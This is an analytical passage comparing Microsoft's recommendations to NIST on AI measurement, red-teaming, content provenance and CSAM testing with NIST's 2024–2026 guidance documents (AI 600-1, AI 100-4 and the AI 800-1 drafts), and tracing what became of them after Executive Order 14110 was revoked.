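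They also conclude that ordinary offline devices can't provide high confidence, because the owner can often interfere with the signing software. They recommend protected hardware inside cameras and recorders. This matters most for people documenting abuses in places without a reliable connection, who can't use a secure online service to sign their footage.

### What platforms do with credentials

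Microsoft warned NIST that none of these methods can work without wide adoption. It was right, and its own social network, LinkedIn, is among the platforms that have been slow to adopt them, although LinkedIn said in 2024 that it would use content credentials to label AI-generated video.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters posted one video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, apparently including LinkedIn. Every platform removed the video's credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

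One video is a very small sample, but two larger audits also found serious gaps. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%), and Pinterest did best with 55%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a repeat of the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for first at 67%, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

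*AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by IPTC, a standards body for the news media, explains LinkedIn's score. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI, which use C2PA, but nothing from Meta, which put a simpler, unsigned tag in its files. Pinterest could read both formats but missed Google's more complex C2PA records. Nobody was trying to deceive the platforms in these cases, and agreement on formats would have prevented many of the failures.

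Microsoft's researchers made a smaller comparison using one signed image from a Microsoft tool. In Young and colleagues' examples, LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube displayed a label after the user had chosen to add one, which a person spreading a fake would not do.

Starting in January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data that meets widely adopted standards and show it to users. Young and colleagues worry that the rule could also cover unsigned data, which anyone can edit. A platform that follows the law might then display a false date or location with an official-looking label.

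None of these audits measures how people interpret the labels. In R23, Microsoft asks NIST to develop ways to study whether people understand and trust the labels, and whether it matters who applied them. This may be the most valuable of the technical recommendations, because better labelling could make people too trusting of unlabelled images. If two-thirds of AI pictures carry a label, for example, people may start to assume that the remaining third are real.

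In R22, Microsoft asks for precise terms and suggests that NIST avoid "deepfake" in official guidance because people use it for anything from a face swap to any realistic AI picture. In R25, it calls for research on marking AI-generated text, especially short passages. A sentence copied from a chatbot has no file to hold a credential, and rewording it can destroy a watermark. Two years later, Young and colleagues left text out of their main analysis because the methods for it were less reliable.

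### Sexual abuse material and the request for a safe harbour

A label does little for a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. Microsoft cites a 2019 report by Sensity AI, which found that 96% of deepfakes were non-consensual intimate imagery. Microsoft also warns that synthetic child sexual abuse material can overwhelm the police with images they can't tell from real ones, making it harder to find children who need help.

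Prevention has to begin before anyone shares an image. Microsoft suggests that developers keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of training data, block harmful prompts and outputs, and forbid such uses in their terms. Companies already use tools such as PhotoDNA to check images against a database of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but a newly generated image won't be in the database. Finding new images requires a classifier, a model trained to recognise such material.

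In R20, Microsoft asks NIST to convene companies and expert bodies, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and StopNCII, to develop good practice. In R21, it asks NIST to explore guidance on measuring and reducing the risk that models produce CSAM. Microsoft makes no equivalent request for measuring NCII, even though it had just described NCII as the great majority of deepfakes.

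R21 also faces a legal obstacle. Microsoft says companies have no clear legal basis for testing whether a model can produce CSAM, because a successful test would create it. They can't lawfully train classifiers on it either. NIST can't change criminal law, so Microsoft asks lawmakers to consider two safe harbours (limited protections from liability). One would let companies use CSAM to train classifiers, and the other would let them generate the prompts and outputs needed to test models.

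The case for a testing safe harbour is strong. Without one, a developer may have to release a model without knowing whether its safeguards work, and offenders will be the first to test them. Indirect tests can help, for example by checking whether a model produces sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. But they can't show for certain whether the model would combine the two, or whether a filter would stop it.

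Testing also carries serious risks. Testers would create illegal images, some of which might resemble real victims, and the images could leak. The work could traumatise staff. A broad exemption might give offenders an excuse for possessing the material, or protect a company that handled it carelessly. Microsoft calls for "robust, appropriate guardrails" on training classifiers but doesn't say what they should be, and it proposes no specific limits on testing.

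Microsoft had already suggested a safer arrangement in its comments on red-teaming, saying that specialised outside bodies with legal permission might have to do all such testing. Lawmakers could authorise a few of these bodies and require them to delete the images promptly and tell developers only how often and in what ways the safeguards failed. Most companies would then never need to handle the material, so lawmakers would have little reason to give them a general exemption for testing.

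## NIST's guidance from 2024 to 2026 compared with the recommendations

NIST had no power to grant safe harbours, but it could address most of Microsoft's other requests in the guidance the order already required. It published four draft documents less than three months after the comment deadline.

### The drafts of April 2024

NIST posted four drafts on 29 April 2024, and the notice in the Federal Register (2024) gave the public until 2 June to comment. AI 600-1 was the companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, AI 100-4 covered synthetic content, AI 100-5 was a plan for international work on standards, and the fourth was a guide to secure software development. None of them was a guide to red-teaming, although 13 of Microsoft's 27 recommendations were about it.

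AI 100-5, which NIST finished in July 2024, lists terminology and testing methods among the most urgent subjects for international standards. Microsoft had also wanted to begin with standards that apply to almost any AI system.

AI 100-4, which followed in November, surveys ways to trace, label and detect synthetic content, and to stop models from producing CSAM and NCII. In R23–R27, Microsoft had mostly asked for new research, tests and preparatory work on standards, and a survey of existing techniques can only be a first step towards those.

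### AI 600-1, the companion for generative AI

NIST published the companion on 26 July 2024, the day it was due. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), usually called AI 600-1, covers twelve risks. Some come from the technology itself, such as confidently stated falsehoods, which NIST calls confabulation. Others come from misuse, such as getting help with weapons or producing abusive images. The list also includes environmental damage, copyright infringement, and unvetted components from suppliers.

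NIST suggests 212 actions to manage these risks, sorted by the functions of the AI RMF: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. In action GV-1.3-002, NIST advises organisations to set minimum levels of performance and use them when deciding whether to launch. Under this advice, the team building the insurers' claims assistant would have to say in advance how many unsupported summaries it would tolerate. Microsoft did not specify such a limit when describing its own process.

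NIST also asks organisations to have a plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007), protection for whistleblowers (GV-2.1-005) and a minimum set of facts for incident reports (GV-4.3-002). Microsoft requested none of these in its 27 recommendations. These actions are voluntary, however, and NIST neither ranks the 212 actions in AI 600-1 nor expects anyone to take every one. A company that adopted the hundred easiest could truthfully say that it follows much of AI 600-1, even if it had no plan for halting a system.

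NIST limited AI 600-1 to risks for which there was already evidence in mid-2024. For instance, it cited research finding that language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offers. Models have improved a lot since then, so that finding is not a reliable guide to the models of 2026.

### AI 800-1, the draft guidelines on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) also appeared in July 2024, but only as a draft. It is mainly for the companies that build foundation models and has seven objectives, each with several practices.

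Suppose a developer plans a model that may be good at finding flaws in software. Before training it, the developer describes a likely attacker, perhaps a gang that wants to hold hospital computers to ransom, and estimates from similar models how much the new one would help that attacker. It then sets a limit on the risk it will accept and protects the model from theft. After training, the developer can start with cheap automated tests and move to more precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. A red team tries to get past the safeguards. The developer releases the model only if the remaining risk is within its limit, preferably with a margin for techniques attackers will learn later. It then watches for misuse and publishes regular reports.

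Under this procedure, a developer that exceeds its limit should change, delay or cancel the release, a decision rule that R7–R19 lacked. The rule has a serious weakness, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to keep refining their limits and gives an increase in expected benefits as one reason. A company that finds its model both more dangerous and more useful than planned could therefore move the limit instead of delaying the release. Outsiders would notice only if the company had published the old limit.

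The U.S. AI Safety Institute also relies more heavily on red-teaming than Microsoft, which saw it mainly as a way to find failures. Under Practice 4.2, a developer should conclude that an attacker is unlikely to succeed only after a well-resourced red team has failed. A red team's failure is weaker evidence than a success, because another team might think of something else. To compensate, the institute recommends giving the red team at least as much information as an attacker would have and comparing its time and skills with the attacker's. If the red team has two weeks and the attacker has a year, the developer should account for the gap or make the red team's task easier.

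The second draft followed in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute added appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks. It also adapted the advice for developers of open models and put more weight on marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds to what is already possible. If criminals can already get convincing scam emails from a free model, a new model that writes equally good ones adds almost no risk. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can hide a gradual rise in risk when successive models each add an acceptably small amount to what the previous one made possible.

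The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) added a section for cloud providers, app developers, hosting platforms and others who handle a model after its developer. This narrowed the gap with Microsoft, which had argued throughout for looking at whole systems. Microsoft had good reason to take that view, because many of the products in its response ran on OpenAI's models.

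AI 800-1 is the closest NIST came to the red-teaming guidelines that the order required. In the Federal Register notice for the second draft, the institute described it as responsive to that part of the order. But AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse, and red-teaming is just one of the many practices it discusses. It would offer little help to someone red-teaming a recruitment tool for discrimination. NIST recommends red-teaming for such harms in AI 600-1 but gives no step-by-step procedure. When Trump revoked the order, no finished NIST document met the requirement.

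### How the recommendations fared

The table compares sixteen of Microsoft's requests and suggestions with AI 600-1 and the first draft of AI 800-1. Appendix A and codes beginning with GV, MS or MG are from AI 600-1, and numbered practices are from AI 800-1.

| Microsoft's request | NIST's text | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| R1: map the field and define its terms | A promise to develop a glossary of terms for managing generative AI risks | In part |
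| R2: define what makes an instrument valid | Each organisation should show that its own metrics are valid (MS-2.13-001) | In part |
| R3: warn about common errors | Warnings about exam-style tests and sensitivity to prompts (Appendix A) and about test data leaking into training (Practice 4.1) | In part |
| R6: keep a catalogue of valid instruments | A few bias benchmarks, named as examples (MS-2.11-001) | Not at all |
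| R7: give example criteria for when to red-team | Each organisation should define where red-teaming would help most (MS-1.1-008) | In part |
| R8: define red-teaming and relate it to other tests | A definition, alongside field tests and consultation with users (Appendix A) | Nearly in full |
| R12: show how red-teaming can reveal whether safeguards work | Use it to monitor safeguards (MG-1.3-002), and consider repeating it after adding new ones (Practice 5.2) | In full |
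| R13: recommend a red-teaming process | Nine recommendations, for misuse only (Practice 4.2) | In part |
| R14: recommend a format for results | A list of what to record, including the team's goal, resources and strategies (Practice 4.2) | In part |
| R16: study gaps in vulnerability databases | Consult those databases for known problems (GV-1.6-003) | Not at all |
| R19: match testers' skills to risks | Descriptions of four kinds of red team (Appendix A) | In part |
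| R21: explore how to measure and reduce the risk of CSAM | Consider safe substitute tasks (Practice 4.1), and filter outputs (MG-3.2-005) | In part |
| R22: use precise terms and consider avoiding "deepfake" | NIST uses "deepfake" several times | Not at all |
| R23: study public understanding and trust of labels | Each organisation should survey and study its own users (MS-2.7-003, MS-3.3-002) | In part |
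| R27: prepare standards for detectors and credential checkers | Organisations should measure the error rates of provenance methods (MS-2.7-005) | In part |
| Unnumbered: make red teams independent | Testers should not have helped develop the model (MS-1.3-003); they should be outside experts (Practice 4.2) | In full |

Many of the partial answers arose because Microsoft asked NIST to do a piece of work and NIST instead told each organisation to do it. This fits the format of AI 600-1, a list of actions for organisations that use the AI RMF, but it doesn't always address the problem. In R23, for example, Microsoft wanted to know whether trust in a label depends on who applied it. A company that surveys only its own users about its own labels can't learn whether they would trust the same label more if a newspaper had applied it.

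Measurement validity is a harder case. Suppose a company uses an automatic classifier to count hateful replies from a chatbot. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 80, but only 60 of those are hateful, and it misses another 60 that are. The chatbot produced 120 hateful replies, so the classifier's count is a third too low. If the company then uses the same classifier to filter replies, the count will fall to zero while 60 hateful replies still get through.

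A company that followed MS-2.13-001 would ask experts to check a sample, estimate these errors and document them. That is good advice. NIST agreed with Microsoft that the science of AI measurement was immature, but it didn't say how small the errors must be for a metric to count as valid. Microsoft had requested that kind of criterion in R2, and the catalogue in R6 depended on it.

NIST's AI 600-1 required less independence from testers than Microsoft usually does. Testers could report to the manager who wants to launch the product, as long as they hadn't helped to develop the model, whereas Microsoft usually has its red team report to a different executive. The first draft of AI 800-1, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, went further than Microsoft and called for outside experts whose incentives don't conflict with finding problems. The stricter rule makes sense for models that might help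 someone build a weapon, but applying it to every office chatbot would be expensive.

NIST also had a broader idea than Microsoft of who can red-team. AI 600-1 treats red-teaming as a form of structured public feedback and includes exercises in which large groups of ordinary people try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft wanted varied teams too, but it stressed expertise and thought non-experts suitable mainly for lower-risk uses. The best choice depends on the harm. Several hundred members of the public might quickly discover that a benefits chatbot misunderstands a regional dialect, which a small team of security specialists could easily miss. But members of the public would be no use for judging whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work.

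Microsoft and the institute used "safe harbour" to mean different things. Microsoft wanted lawmakers to protect companies that test for CSAM. Practice 6.4 of the institute's guidance asks companies to promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test their models in good faith. Such a promise can't protect anyone from criminal law, so it doesn't provide the protection Microsoft wanted. The institute's substitute tasks help a little, but they have the same limits as any indirect test.

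NIST and Microsoft also differed on terminology. NIST kept the term "deepfake", although it replaced another popular term, "hallucination", with "confabulation", partly because some commenters thought "hallucination" made models sound human. It counted watermarks and fingerprints as forms of provenance tracking, whereas Microsoft had treated provenance and watermarking as separate. NIST also asked organisations to measure false positives and false negatives when they verify content, including content with cryptographic signatures, although Microsoft had told it that C2PA tools produce neither.

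### Whether Microsoft influenced the text

A match between Microsoft's requests and NIST's text doesn't show that Microsoft caused it. In AI 600-1, NIST says only that comments on several requests for information informed its work. It gives more credit to a public working group on generative AI, which focused on governance, provenance, pre-release testing and incident disclosure. That focus explains why AI 600-1 has so many actions on provenance and covers incident disclosure at length, a topic Microsoft had skipped.

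Microsoft also commented on the draft of AI 600-1 on 2 June 2024. NIST lists more than 80 comments on that draft, including ones from Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft's trade association, BSA (2024), asked NIST in May to fit its red-teaming advice to specific circumstances and to revise its recommendations on independent audits. In the final text, whether red-teaming is warranted depends on the context of use, and the strength of independent evaluation should be proportional to the risk. Microsoft, BSA and ITI had all wanted red-teaming to depend on risk, but NIST might well have reached the same view without them.

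Microsoft's unusual requests are a better test of its influence, because a match would be harder to explain by common opinion. The best examples are R16, which asks for a NIST report on two named vulnerability databases, and R22, which makes a suggestion about the term "deepfake". NIST followed neither in AI 600-1. Microsoft may still have strengthened NIST's general views on measurement or risk-based testing, but NIST clearly didn't work from Microsoft's list.

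Other organisations also have difficulty showing that they influenced AI 800-1. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. SIIA, which represents software and information companies, had asked the institute to recognise how limited the measurement of misuse risk still is. In a footnote to the second draft, the institute conceded that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science. The footnote fits SIIA's request, but SIIA may not have prompted it, since more than 70 experts had commented on the first draft and the institute had already discussed the limits of measurement in that draft.

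### After the order's revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the institute released the second draft of AI 800-1. NIST had not yet finished its red-teaming guidelines, and the revocation ended the reporting duty that would have given them some force.

The revocation didn't cancel the guidance. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), NIST had developed AI 600-1 only "in part" to fulfil the order. The U.S. AI Safety Institute based the second draft of AI 800-1 on an act of Congress and a national security memorandum as well as the order, and kept it open for comments until 15 March 2025. In March 2026, NIST still presented AI 800-1 on its own page as a second draft, although some websites describe it as final.

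AI 600-1 may have to change along with the AI RMF. Its twelve risks include misinformation, environmental impacts and harmful bias, which are close to the topics that the White House wants removed from the framework. If NIST applied the same instruction to AI 600-1, it would have to rewrite or drop up to three of the twelve risks.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its later work bears more directly on Microsoft's requests about evaluation. In January 2026 CAISI published AI 800-2, a draft with advice on choosing and running automated benchmarks for language models and reporting the results. This overlaps with R3, on common errors, and R5, on what developers should disclose about an instrument. But in R1 Microsoft had asked NIST to cover a much wider range of instruments, including surveys, competitions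 and trials in real use, which automated benchmarks can't replace.
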